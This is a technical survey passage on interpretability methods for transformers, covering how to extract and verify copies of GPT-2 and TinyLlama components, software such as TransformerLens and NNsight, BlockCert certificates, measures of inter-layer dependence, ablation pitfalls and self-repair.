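The example MLP has only four arrays to copy, but GPT-2's code stores its matrices with the input dimension first, the reverse of PyTorch's ordinary linear layer. Forgetting to transpose the 768 × 3,072 matrix causes an error because the shapes don't match. The output matrix of GPT-2's attention is 768 × 768, so the same mistake there causes no error and goes unnoticed until someone compares the outputs.

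To match the original, a copy needs the same settings as well as the same weights. GPT-2's MLP uses an approximation to GELU, a smooth version of the function that sets negative numbers to zero. At an input of 2.5, exact GELU gives 2.4845 and the approximation gives 2.4849. A copy that used the exact function would be off by 0.0004 in that neuron, which is easy to mistake for rounding error. Both the original and the copy also have to be in evaluation mode, because in training mode GPT-2's dropout sets a random tenth of the MLP's output entries to zero.

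Duplicating the module object in memory copies its weights, settings and code together. It also copies any attached hooks, so the researcher should remove those first. Rewriting the component from scratch takes more work and is more error-prone, but researchers need to do it to run the component in other software or change its internal steps.

### Replaying the inputs and comparing outputs

In a replay, even a correct copy may not match the recorded outputs to the last digit, because programs that add the same numbers in different orders round differently. *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide from the developers of the widely used analysis library TransformerLens, gives the differences they normally see between their models and the Hugging Face originals.

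| Number format and attention code | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, attention computed step by step ("eager") | below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's fused attention | below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (BF16), eager attention | below 0.01 |

In the first setting, the guide treats any difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. It also describes an easy way to tell rounding from a bug by running both versions in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors then shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a bug's effect stays the same size. A rounding difference of 0.00003 would fall to about 0.0000000000003, but the GELU error would stay at 0.0004.

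A fixed tolerance can also reject a correct copy. Near 3,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.00024 apart, so a single rounding step can exceed a tolerance of 0.0001. Entries of that size occur in the vectors with very large norms that some models produce at the first token. The error relative to the vector's norm is therefore worth reporting alongside the absolute error for each token.

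Recorded inputs test a copy better than random ones. The TransformerLens module *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_outputs* can compare every component of a model with its original, by default on generated inputs and with a tolerance of 0.0001. A test on generated inputs catches wrong weights, but it can miss errors that matter only for inputs of a certain size. For example, implementations of RMSNorm avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the mean square before taking the root. Suppose this constant is 0.000001 in the original and 0.00001 in the copy. For random inputs with a mean square of 1, the outputs differ by less than 0.001%. If the real inputs have a mean square of 0.0001, the copy's outputs are about 4% too small.

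### Putting the copy back

For the second test, a forward hook replaces the original MLP's output with the copy's. The researcher runs the model on some text with and without this hook and compares the loss at every token. Comparing only the average loss can hide differences, since a rise of 0.5 at one token and a fall of 0.5 at another cancel out. Including texts of different lengths from the recorded ones helps, because a copy may contain something specific to the recording, such as a mask for exactly 24 tokens.

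An unchanged loss could also mean that the replacement never took effect. As a control, the researcher can make the hook return zeros. If the loss still doesn't change, either the hook isn't working or the MLP has no measurable effect on that text. In the second case, even a badly wrong copy would pass the loss test, and only the replay test could detect the error.

The hook has to be removed after the test, or it will affect every later run, including baseline runs. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library's usual command for clearing hooks does not remove those marked as permanent.

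### What changes for an attention sublayer

An attention sublayer needs more inputs than an MLP, and most of them do not come from the residual stream.

| Input to record | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at all positions | The copy cannot compute keys and values for the missing tokens |
| Attention mask | Tokens can attend to later tokens or to padding |
| Position tables, in models with rotary encoding | Scores no longer depend on the distance between tokens |
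| Cached keys and values, during generation | Earlier tokens disappear from the text |

The key-value cache can cause two problems. When a model generates text, it usually processes one new token at a time and takes the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache, so a hook records a hidden state for only one position. The attention module also adds the new token's key and value to the cache during the call. If the researcher saved only a reference to the cache, it already contains the new token at replay, and the copy adds it again. Recording one pass over a complete text with the cache switched off avoids both problems.

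Llama and many other models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles proportional to its position. Position then affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. A replay that numbers the tokens from 0 instead of 100 will still match the original scores, because every query and key is off by the same rotation. But if the replay uses cached keys that the original model had already rotated, the same mistake changes the scores, so a copy that passes on complete texts can still fail during generation.

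TransformerLens's developers recommend testing with one token first, then five to ten, then longer texts. With a single token, the softmax has only one score and gives it a weight of one, whatever the query, key or rotation, so the output depends only on the value and output matrices and their biases. If the one-token test passes and a longer one fails, the likely causes are the queries, keys, mask or position tables. The debugging guide also suggests comparing intermediate results. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output does not, the usual cause is a wrong number of key-value heads or a wrong division into heads.

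GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with a single matrix that turns 768 numbers into 2,304. Together with the output matrix and the biases, the attention sublayer has 2,362,368 parameters. To extract one of its twelve heads, a researcher copies 64 columns each for the query, key and value from that matrix, along with their biases, and the matching 64 rows of the output matrix. Each head therefore has 196,800 parameters. The 768 parameters left over after counting all twelve heads are the output bias, which isn't specific to any head.

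Other models have their own requirements, many of which appear in the code reference for TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components` package. DeepSeek's attention compresses queries, keys and values through shared intermediate steps, so it has no separate matrices for them. BLOOM's attention and MLP modules take the residual stream as an extra input and add it to their result. A hook on the MLP therefore records the sum, and the researcher has to subtract the extra input to get the update.

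### Software and the errors it guards against

Plain PyTorch hooks are enough for one module, but the code becomes unwieldy when an experiment involves many. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, write the same intervention with hooks and with their library, NNsight. The intervention sets three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model completes "The truth is the", which changes the completion from "truth" to "lie". It takes six lines with hooks and three with NNsight. NNsight gives access to the inputs, outputs and gradients of every module inside a single block of code. It can also send the experiment to a shared server, which helps with models too large for a researcher's own machines.

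NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code and keeps each model's own module names and output formats, so changes in Hugging Face's code can break an experiment. Blocks in *transformers* used to return a tuple whose first element was the array of activations. Since version 4.54, Llama and Qwen blocks have returned the array itself. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

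Old code took the array out of the tuple with `output[0]`. On the new array, `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch. In a batch of eight, an ablation that sets `output[0]` to zero then affects only one text, and the average effect looks much smaller than it is. With only one text in the batch, the ablation works as before, so a quick trial would not reveal the problem. The expression `output[0][:, -1]` used to select the last token of every text. On the new array, it selects the last coordinate of the vector at every token of the first text. Formats can also differ within one model. In NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, a GPT-2 block returns an array, while its attention module returns a tuple.

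Dumas's library, nnterp, adds uniform names on top of NNsight. `layers_output[5]` returns an array of activations for every supported model, whatever format the model uses. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to one and that interventions change the predictions. These checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. They cannot catch wrong numbers in an array of the right shape. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also cautions that a model may transform its attention probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. Dumas still lists access to queries, keys and values as a planned feature.

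TransformerLens originally reimplemented every architecture in its own code. Researchers could use the same analysis code on every supported model, but each new architecture took a lot of work, and any deviation from the original was a potential bug. Version 3.0, announced in April 2026, instead wraps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks with uniform names to it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supports 48 architectures.

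The new version also leaves the weights as published. Earlier versions changed them on loading by folding the learned scale of each normalization into the next weights and subtracting the mean from every vector that a component adds to the stream. TransformerLens now does this only when the user switches on a compatibility mode. A user who didn't know about the old default could easily draw wrong conclusions from an extracted component. For example, if the original MLP's update is (3, 1), the processed one is (1, −1), and its length falls from 3.16 to 1.41. The model's predictions stay the same because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, but measurements of each MLP's update size would differ.

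Processing also affects the final comparison, because one step shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore lists comparison with Hugging Face logits among the tasks for which processing should stay off. Researchers who must use processed weights can compare probabilities instead.

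Replay tests are still necessary when a tool wraps the original model. TransformerLens 3.0 still computes normalizations with its own code, and for several attention designs it rebuilds the calculation so that hooks can run between the steps. Hook names can also be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes `attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the attention output, but the code reference supports only the second. A researcher can check by adding the recorded value to the block's input. If the sum equals the input of the second normalization, the hook recorded the attention output.

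| Tool | Code that runs | Weights after loading | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Original | As published | Inputs and outputs of one module per hook |
| NNsight | Original | As published | Every module, under the model's own names |
| nnterp | Original, through NNsight | As published | Blocks, attention and MLPs under uniform names |
| TransformerLens before 3.0 | Reimplementation | Folded and centred | Uniform hooks, including steps inside attention |
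| TransformerLens 3.0 | Original, with some parts rebuilt | As published | Uniform hooks; some need compatibility mode |

### BlockCert: copies with certificates

Most researchers check their copies informally, if at all. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) makes the check repeatable. It extracts whole blocks, including the residual connection, and records in a certificate file how closely each copy matched the original on a stated set of prompts. The certificate also contains a hash of each data file, so anyone can confirm that they have the same weights and recompute the results.

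For each block, BlockCert records the residual stream going in, the stream coming out and the attention mask. It then copies the weights, normalization settings, masks and position tables into plain arrays, and a small Python program applies them in a fixed order. BlockCert does not train or simplify the copy further, so Andric attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between this program and the original code.

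The error at token t of prompt p is the distance between the copy's output x̂ and the original output x:

e(p, t) = ‖x̂(p, t) − x(p, t)‖

The certificate reports the largest and the average error over all tokens, along with three measures of coverage:

- Activation coverage is the share of tokens with an error of at most a small threshold, such as 0.01.
- Path coverage is the share of tokens for which masks and other discrete choices match exactly.
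- Loss coverage is the share of the original model's total loss that falls on tokens whose loss changes by no more than a threshold such as 0.001 when the copy replaces the block.

Suppose three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 5, and inserting the copy changes those losses by 0, 0.0005 and 0.003. The first two changes are within the threshold, so loss coverage is (1 + 2)/8, or 37.5%, even though two of the three tokens pass. Andric typically certified a block if its activation coverage was at least 94% and its loss coverage at least 90%.

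In GPT-2 small, the copy of the first block had an average error of 0.0000002 on two prompts. The main tests used TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small chat model with 22 blocks, on four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and ten more varied ones (251 tokens). Activation coverage was about 100% for eight of the blocks and about 95.5% for most of the middle blocks. Three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B also met the certification thresholds. Extracting five TinyLlama blocks took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

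Block 15 had the lowest activation coverage, at about 94.5%. On one prompt with several phrases related to safety, it fell to 91%. Andric found that the errors there were concentrated in a few tokens with relatively large keys and values. Loss coverage remained at 100%, so the errors had almost no effect on predictions.

The gap between block 15 and most of the middle blocks means little, because it may be a single token. The four short prompts have 23, 21, 24 and 22 tokens. If the copy misses one token in each, average coverage is 95.5%, the figure for most middle blocks. One more miss lowers it to 94.5%. However, the blocks directly before and after block 15 had coverage of about 100%.

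Some of the published errors also seem to be mislabeled. Andric lists 0.024 as the worst error for block 15 on the ten varied prompts, but elsewhere gives the same value as the average. If the average is 0.024 and about 95% of tokens have errors below 0.01, the remaining tokens must have errors of about 0.3 on average, so the worst error must be at least that large.

Andric then assembled a complete TinyLlama from the 22 extracted blocks. He calls it a stitched model, although no learned map joins its parts. On the ten varied prompts, the original and assembled models both had a perplexity of 253.1618, differing by 0.00006. They also chose the same next token for every prompt in a small set of questions and factual statements. In a related replay with extracted blocks, the two models' residual streams differed by up to 2.13, so perplexity can stay nearly the same while internal states measurably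 diverge.

These results show that Andric's program reproduces the original blocks on the tested prompts. The check is useful because it would have exposed a wrong mask, position table or bias. But the copied blocks contain the original weights, so any correct reimplementation should agree closely with the original. Agreement is therefore no evidence that anyone understands what the blocks compute, and Andric acknowledges that interpreting the extracted weights remains a separate task. Even the evidence that the program copies the blocks correctly is limited, because the longest prompt has 36 tokens and the tests would miss any error that appears only in longer texts.

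### From block errors to the error of the whole model

Certificates for single blocks don't show how much errors can grow when several copies run in sequence. Andric proves an upper bound on this growth and checks the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The bound uses each block's Lipschitz constant L, which means that the block's outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs.

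Let Bᵢ be an original block and B̂ᵢ its copy, and let xᵢ and x̂ᵢ be the streams that enter them in the original model and the assembled one. Write δᵢ for the distance between the two streams. After the block, the distance is at most the sum of two parts:

δᵢ₊₁ ≤ ‖B̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ) − B̂ᵢ(xᵢ)‖ + ‖B̂ᵢ(xᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ Lᵢδᵢ + εᵢ

The first part is the existing difference after it has passed through the copy, which stretches it by at most Lᵢ. The second is the copy's own error on the original input, which is at most εᵢ. Both models start from the same embedding, so δ₀ = 0. Applying the inequality to three blocks in turn gives

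δ₃ ≤ ε₀L₁L₂ + ε₁L₂ + ε₂

The bound multiplies each block's error by the constants of all the blocks after it and adds the results. For three blocks, each with an error of 0.01 and a constant of 10, the bound is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11. If the constants are 1, the bound is 0.03.

Andric's theorem assumes that the copy's error stays below εᵢ for every possible input, which no set of recordings can establish. But the proof uses the error only at xᵢ, the stream in the original model, and BlockCert records that error. The measured maximum error is therefore enough for the recorded texts. The Lipschitz constant is harder to obtain because it must also cover the assembled model's slightly different streams.

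For five TinyLlama blocks, Andric estimated constants between about 160,000 and 600,000. A constant of 100,000, which is below all of these estimates, raises the bound in the three-block example from 1.11 to about 100 million. With 22 blocks at that constant, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone would add 2 × 10¹⁰² to the bound, while the largest difference measured in TinyLlama was 2.13.

The constants are so large because they combine worst cases. The calculation assumes that at every step the error points in the direction that the weight matrix stretches most, which real errors rarely do. A constant of exactly 1 is also unrealistic, because the residual connection passes every difference on at full size, and the update would have to avoid ever increasing it. For now, running the assembled model and measuring the difference gives a far better estimate than the theorem, but only for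 the texts tested.

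## Measuring how far a layer depends on the layers before it

A copied layer can pass every replay test and still do nothing recognizable without the layers before it. The recorded inputs already contain everything those earlier layers wrote, so a replay cannot separate what the layer does by itself from how it responds to their output. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this dependence by running a group of layers several times with different members removed and comparing the results.

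### The interaction between two layers

Let gᵢ be the update of layer i and gⱼ the update of a later layer j. In a normal run, layer i changes the stream from h to h + gᵢ(h), and layer j then adds gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)). Without layer i, layer j would read h itself and add gⱼ(h). The interaction is the difference between these two updates:

δᵢⱼ(h) = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

If it is zero, layer j writes the same update whether or not layer i has run.

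The same quantity follows from whole runs, without looking inside layer j. Write F(i, j) for the stream after both layers, F(i) and F(j) for the stream after only one of them, and F(∅) for the untouched input h. Then

F(i, j) − F(i) − F(j) + F(∅)
= [h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))] − [h + gᵢ(h)] − [h + gⱼ(h)] + h
= gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

Mathematicians call this kind of alternating sum inclusion–exclusion. It starts from the joint result and takes away whatever each layer explains alone.

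Suppose the stream is a single number. Layer 1 always adds 2, and layer 2 adds max(0, h − 1), where h is its input.

| Layers that run | Result from h = 0 | Result from h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9 |
| Layer 1 only | 2 | 5 |
| Layer 2 only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 |
| Interaction | 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 9 − 5 − 5 + 3 = 2 |

When h = 0, layer 2 adds 1 in the full run and 0 by itself, so its whole update depends on layer 1. When h = 3, it adds 4 in the full run and 2 by itself, so the interaction accounts for half of its update. How much a layer depends on earlier layers therefore varies with the input, and a single figure for a layer is always an average over some set of texts.

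Even simple layers can have a non-zero interaction. If layer 2 added half of whatever it read, the interaction would be 1 for every h, because layer 1 always adds 2.

### Three or more layers

A layer may also respond only when several earlier layers have all run. To isolate that part for three layers, Kim and Lim subtract the results of the three pairs from the joint result, add back the three single-layer results, and subtract the input:

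U(1, 2, 3) = F(1, 2, 3) − F(1, 2) − F(1, 3) − F(2, 3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(∅)

For a set T of k layers, the general formula is

U(T) = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) F(S), summed over all subsets S of T

where |S| is the number of layers in S. Kim and Lim call U(T) the connected component. Suppose the example has a third layer that adds max(0, h − 2). Starting from h = 0, all three layers give 4, the pairs give 3, 2 and 0, the single layers give 2, 0 and 0, and the input is 0. The connected component is 4 − 5 + 2 − 0 = 1. This matches what layer 3 does, since it adds 1 in the full run and nothing in any run that lacks layer 1 or layer 2.

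Everything in this alternating sum cancels except the last layer's updates on different inputs. Kim and Lim therefore divide the length of U(T) by the length of the last layer's update in the full run. In the two-layer example, this normalized value is 1 starting from h = 0 and 0.5 starting from h = 3. The value can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage. For example, if a layer adds 1 when its predecessor is present and −1 when it is absent, the interaction is 2, twice the size of the layer's actual update.

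### Growth during training

Kim and Lim applied the measure to seven models with public training checkpoints: five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. They measured every window of two to six adjacent layers on text from Wikipedia. The table gives the average normalized value for four of the models at the first and last checkpoints studied. For Pythia, the first checkpoint is the untrained network, and for the other two families it is the earliest released.

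| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.03 → 0.72 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

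The value rose with training in all 35 combinations of model and window length. In an untrained network, smaller groups of layers already account for almost everything that six layers produce together. After training, the six-layer component is often about as long as the last layer's whole update. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth became clear only after about 2 billion of the 134 billion training tokens.

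The growth factors for long windows overstate the change, because the effect of larger updates compounds with each added layer. Suppose every layer adds a fixed fraction a of the stream it reads. The normalized value for k layers is then (a/(1 + a))^(k − 1). If training raises a from 0.5 to 1, the value grows 1.5-fold for two layers and 7.6-fold for six. Kim and Lim acknowledge that they do not adjust for the size of the earlier layers' updates. But in this simple model the value always falls as windows get longer, and in most of the trained models it doesn't, so larger updates of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

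### Deleting the connected component

To test whether predictions rely on the connected component, Kim and Lim computed it for each token and subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the window. With two layers, this keeps layer i's update but replaces layer j's update with the one it would have written without layer i. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same point. Each cell in the table gives the factor by which perplexity rose after subtracting the component, followed by the factor for the random vector.

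| Layers in window | Pythia-410M | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-1B | Amber-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 / 3.5 | 6.6 / 3.0 | 218 / 18.6 | 2.3 / 1.20 |
| 3 | 8.2 / 2.8 | 809 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 1.9 | 1.8 / 1.05 |
| 4 | 4.7 / 2.2 | 63 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 2.1 | 1.1 / 1.04 |
| 5 | 6.4 / 5.9 | 1,472 / 162 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 2.7 / 1.09 |
| 6 | 19.8 / 9.4 | 1,253 / 898 | 19.8 / 7.8 | 1.8 / 1.20 |

Deleting the component did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases. For windows of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, deletion raised perplexity 809-fold, from 19.3 to about 15,600, while the random vector raised it 2.0-fold, to about 39. The consistent direction is more informative than any single factor, because the factors vary widely between window lengths. In OLMo-1B, the factor is 218 for two layers and 2.5 for three. In Amber-7B, the margins are narrow throughout. For six layers in Pythia-6.9B, even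 the random vector raised perplexity 898-fold, because the subtracted vector is on average 1.4 times as long as the last layer's entire update, and almost any vector of that length does severe damage.

A random vector is also a lenient control because, in a stream with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most of what later layers read. The connected component consists of updates, so it lies in directions where the layer normally writes. A harder test would subtract the component computed for a different token, or an equally long part of the same layer's update that does not depend on earlier layers. Without such a test, the experiment shows that later layers use the component, but not that they depend on it more than on the rest of the layer's output.

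### Why similar states do not mean independent layers

Successive states of the residual stream resemble each other mostly because each layer adds its output to the stream, and a layer can still depend on the layers before it. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), layer i adds (0, 1), and layer j reads the second coordinate and adds it again. The stream then goes from (10, 0) to (10, 1) to (10, 2). Each state has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the next, but layer j would have added nothing without layer i.

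In real models, how much two layers interact is loosely related to how similar their states are. Kim and Lim compared each pair's interaction with its CKA score, a standard measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same tokens. In all seven models, pairs with more similar states tended to interact less, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66.

Neither measure reliably identifies layers that a model can do without. When Kim and Lim removed the two adjacent layers of Amber-7B with the most similar states, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 55.7, but removing the pair with the weakest interaction raised it only to 23.8. In Pythia-1B, removing the pair with the weakest interaction, two very early layers, raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233, whereas removing the pair with the most similar states raised it to 76. A layer can depend little on its neighbours and still contribute a lot to the model's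 predictions on its own.

### Inputs that no text would produce

An exact computation of the connected component of k layers takes 2ᵏ partial runs, which is 64 for six layers and almost 17 million for all 24 layers of Pythia-410M. Kim and Lim therefore stopped at six layers. They used adjacent layers, so dependence between distant layers remains largely unmeasured.

The partial runs also give layers unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, if the stream is at least 2 before layer 2 for every text, training never shaped that layer's response to 0. An interaction computed from that response partly reflects how the layer behaves on inputs it would never normally receive.

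Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which any ablation can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the text. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value carries false information, either by making the text look like a different one or by contradicting what other components have written. Only the effect of deletion reflects how important the component is.

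Zero is a poor replacement because nothing makes it neutral, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Suppose a neuron's activation is 12 when a statement is true and 8 when it is false. Setting it to 0 looks like removing the neuron, but 0 is much further towards the "false" side than any real false statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale. If a is the normal activation, a′ the activation for the opposite statement and m their midpoint, a replacement value v has the dose

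λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

The normal activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the opposite statement's activation has a dose of −1. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × 10/(8 − 12) = −5 for the true statement in the example. For the false statement the dose is +5, so "removing" the neuron this way strengthens the correct answer.

Researchers can stay closer to normal activations by replacing a component's output with its average over many texts (mean ablation) or its value on another text (resample ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that these methods delete only what varies across the chosen texts. Both can still give later layers misleading information (spoofing), because a value from another text carries information about that text, and an average may be a value that no text produces.

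Li and Janson instead search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. No replacement that ignores the text can do less harm on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, none of which beats the best one. Any extra damage from another such method is therefore spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So on this task, most of a typical ablation score came from the replacement value. However, researchers have to find the best constant by training for each component and task, and it may be a value the component never takes.

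Removing many updates at once makes the problem worse. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed all attention updates or all MLP updates in Pythia-410M from a chosen layer onwards. On one prompt, suppressing attention from the first layer moved the model's original top choice to rank 346, while suppressing the MLPs moved it to rank 29,138. They suggest that the choice of the next token depends more directly on the MLPs. But in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a rank of 29,138 is no better than chance, so the model had stopped working. When suppression began at layer 6, the ranks were 13 for attention and 12 for the MLPs, and at layer 10 they were 9 and 2. The study covers only two prompts, too few to settle which sublayer matters more.

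### Dependence in ordinary runs

Some dependence can be seen without removing any part of the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded every layer's updates on about 100,000 tokens and compared their directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such updates are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The updates of layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

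Unrelated vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach −0.2. The pattern also develops through training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear at 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, which is causal evidence that the second layer responds to the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect, so results from GPT-2, the usual test model for this kind of research, may not apply to other models.

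### Self-repair

When a later layer cancels part of an earlier one, removing the earlier layer does less harm than its own update would suggest. The two-layer formula shows why. The stream loses

F(i, j) − F(j) = gᵢ(h) + δᵢⱼ(h)

which is layer i's update plus the interaction. Suppose layer 1 adds 3 to the score of the correct token, and layer 2 subtracts a third of whatever it reads. Starting from 0, the final score is 3 − 1 = 2. Without layer 1 it is 0, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The interaction of −1 has offset part of the loss.

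This offset is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. The direct effect is what the component itself contributes to that logit. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

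According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known case was in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of name-completion prompt that Li and Janson used. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and found that removing all three lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight later heads, the backup name movers, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the increase in the backups' contribution had limited the damage. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the repair to two other heads, which normally lower the predicted name's score but lower it less once the name movers are gone, because there is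 less to suppress.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays. After they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. At middle depths, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected was the source of such robustness.

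Self-repair is less regular on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads on up to a million tokens of varied text and found some repair in every model family they tested. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, and the prediction sometimes even improved. They estimate that the final normalization, which rescales the remaining updates after a removal, may account for 30% of the repair. They doubt that any single mechanism explains the rest.

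Ahmad and colleagues argue that one does. In their view, nothing switches on after an ablation, because the later components were already opposing the earlier one, like layer 2 in the example above. They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. They set one or two key neurons to different doses and measured how much each later unit, such as a neuron, contributed to the verdict. If a unit switches on only when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it has been opposing the signal all along, its contribution should follow a straight line:

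contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is the unit's contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is the strength of its response to the key neurons. A negative γ means the unit contributes more as their signal weakens. Of 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

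Gong and colleagues' measurements are partly consistent with this account. The backup heads were already active as a group, contributing 0.57 before any removal, and their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied a single one-word task and chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line. Their account is the simplest available for these cases, but it doesn't yet explain the irregular repair that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text.

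### What self-repair does to ablation scores

Spoofing usually makes a component look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important. Both can affect the same score, so a moderate effect might come from a minor component with a badly chosen replacement or from a major one that other components compensate for. Comparing the ablation effect with the direct effect helps tell these cases apart. McGrath and colleagues found that in Chinchilla the two measures agreed poorly except in late layers, and that the direct effect was larger on most prompts.

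The backups are harder to find because removing one from an intact model may change nothing. Suppose either of two heads is enough to raise a score by 3. Removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when researchers look at each component only in the intact model. In this example, the inclusion–exclusion sum is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, which reveals the backup. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times the combined damage from removing them separately.

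Their method first removes a known set of components, then ranks all the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. After they removed the three name movers, a documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed. However, across twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, the average rank correlation between the score and measured repair was only 0.12.

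The researcher also has to know in advance which components to remove. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a function that three heads share.

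## Working out what an isolated component does

A component's weights determine how it responds to any input, but not which inputs it receives. Some methods for working out its function use only the weights. Others also need a recorded run of the model, and a third group changes the component's output and measures the effect on the model's prediction.

### Reading the weights

In GPT-2 Small, a head's query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, and its output matrix W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768. These matrices are hard to interpret one at a time. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K, for example, changes every query and key but leaves every attention score the same. Researchers therefore look at two products. If xᵢ is the normalized stream at position i, written as a row, and we ignore biases, then

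score between i and j = xᵢ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼᵀ / √64

update at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ (W_V W_O)

The query-key matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_V W_O determines what it adds to the stream. Both are 768 × 768 but have a rank of at most 64, so each responds to at most 64 independent directions in the stream. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) includes the biases by appending a constant 1 to each input, which gives the output-value matrix a rank of 65.

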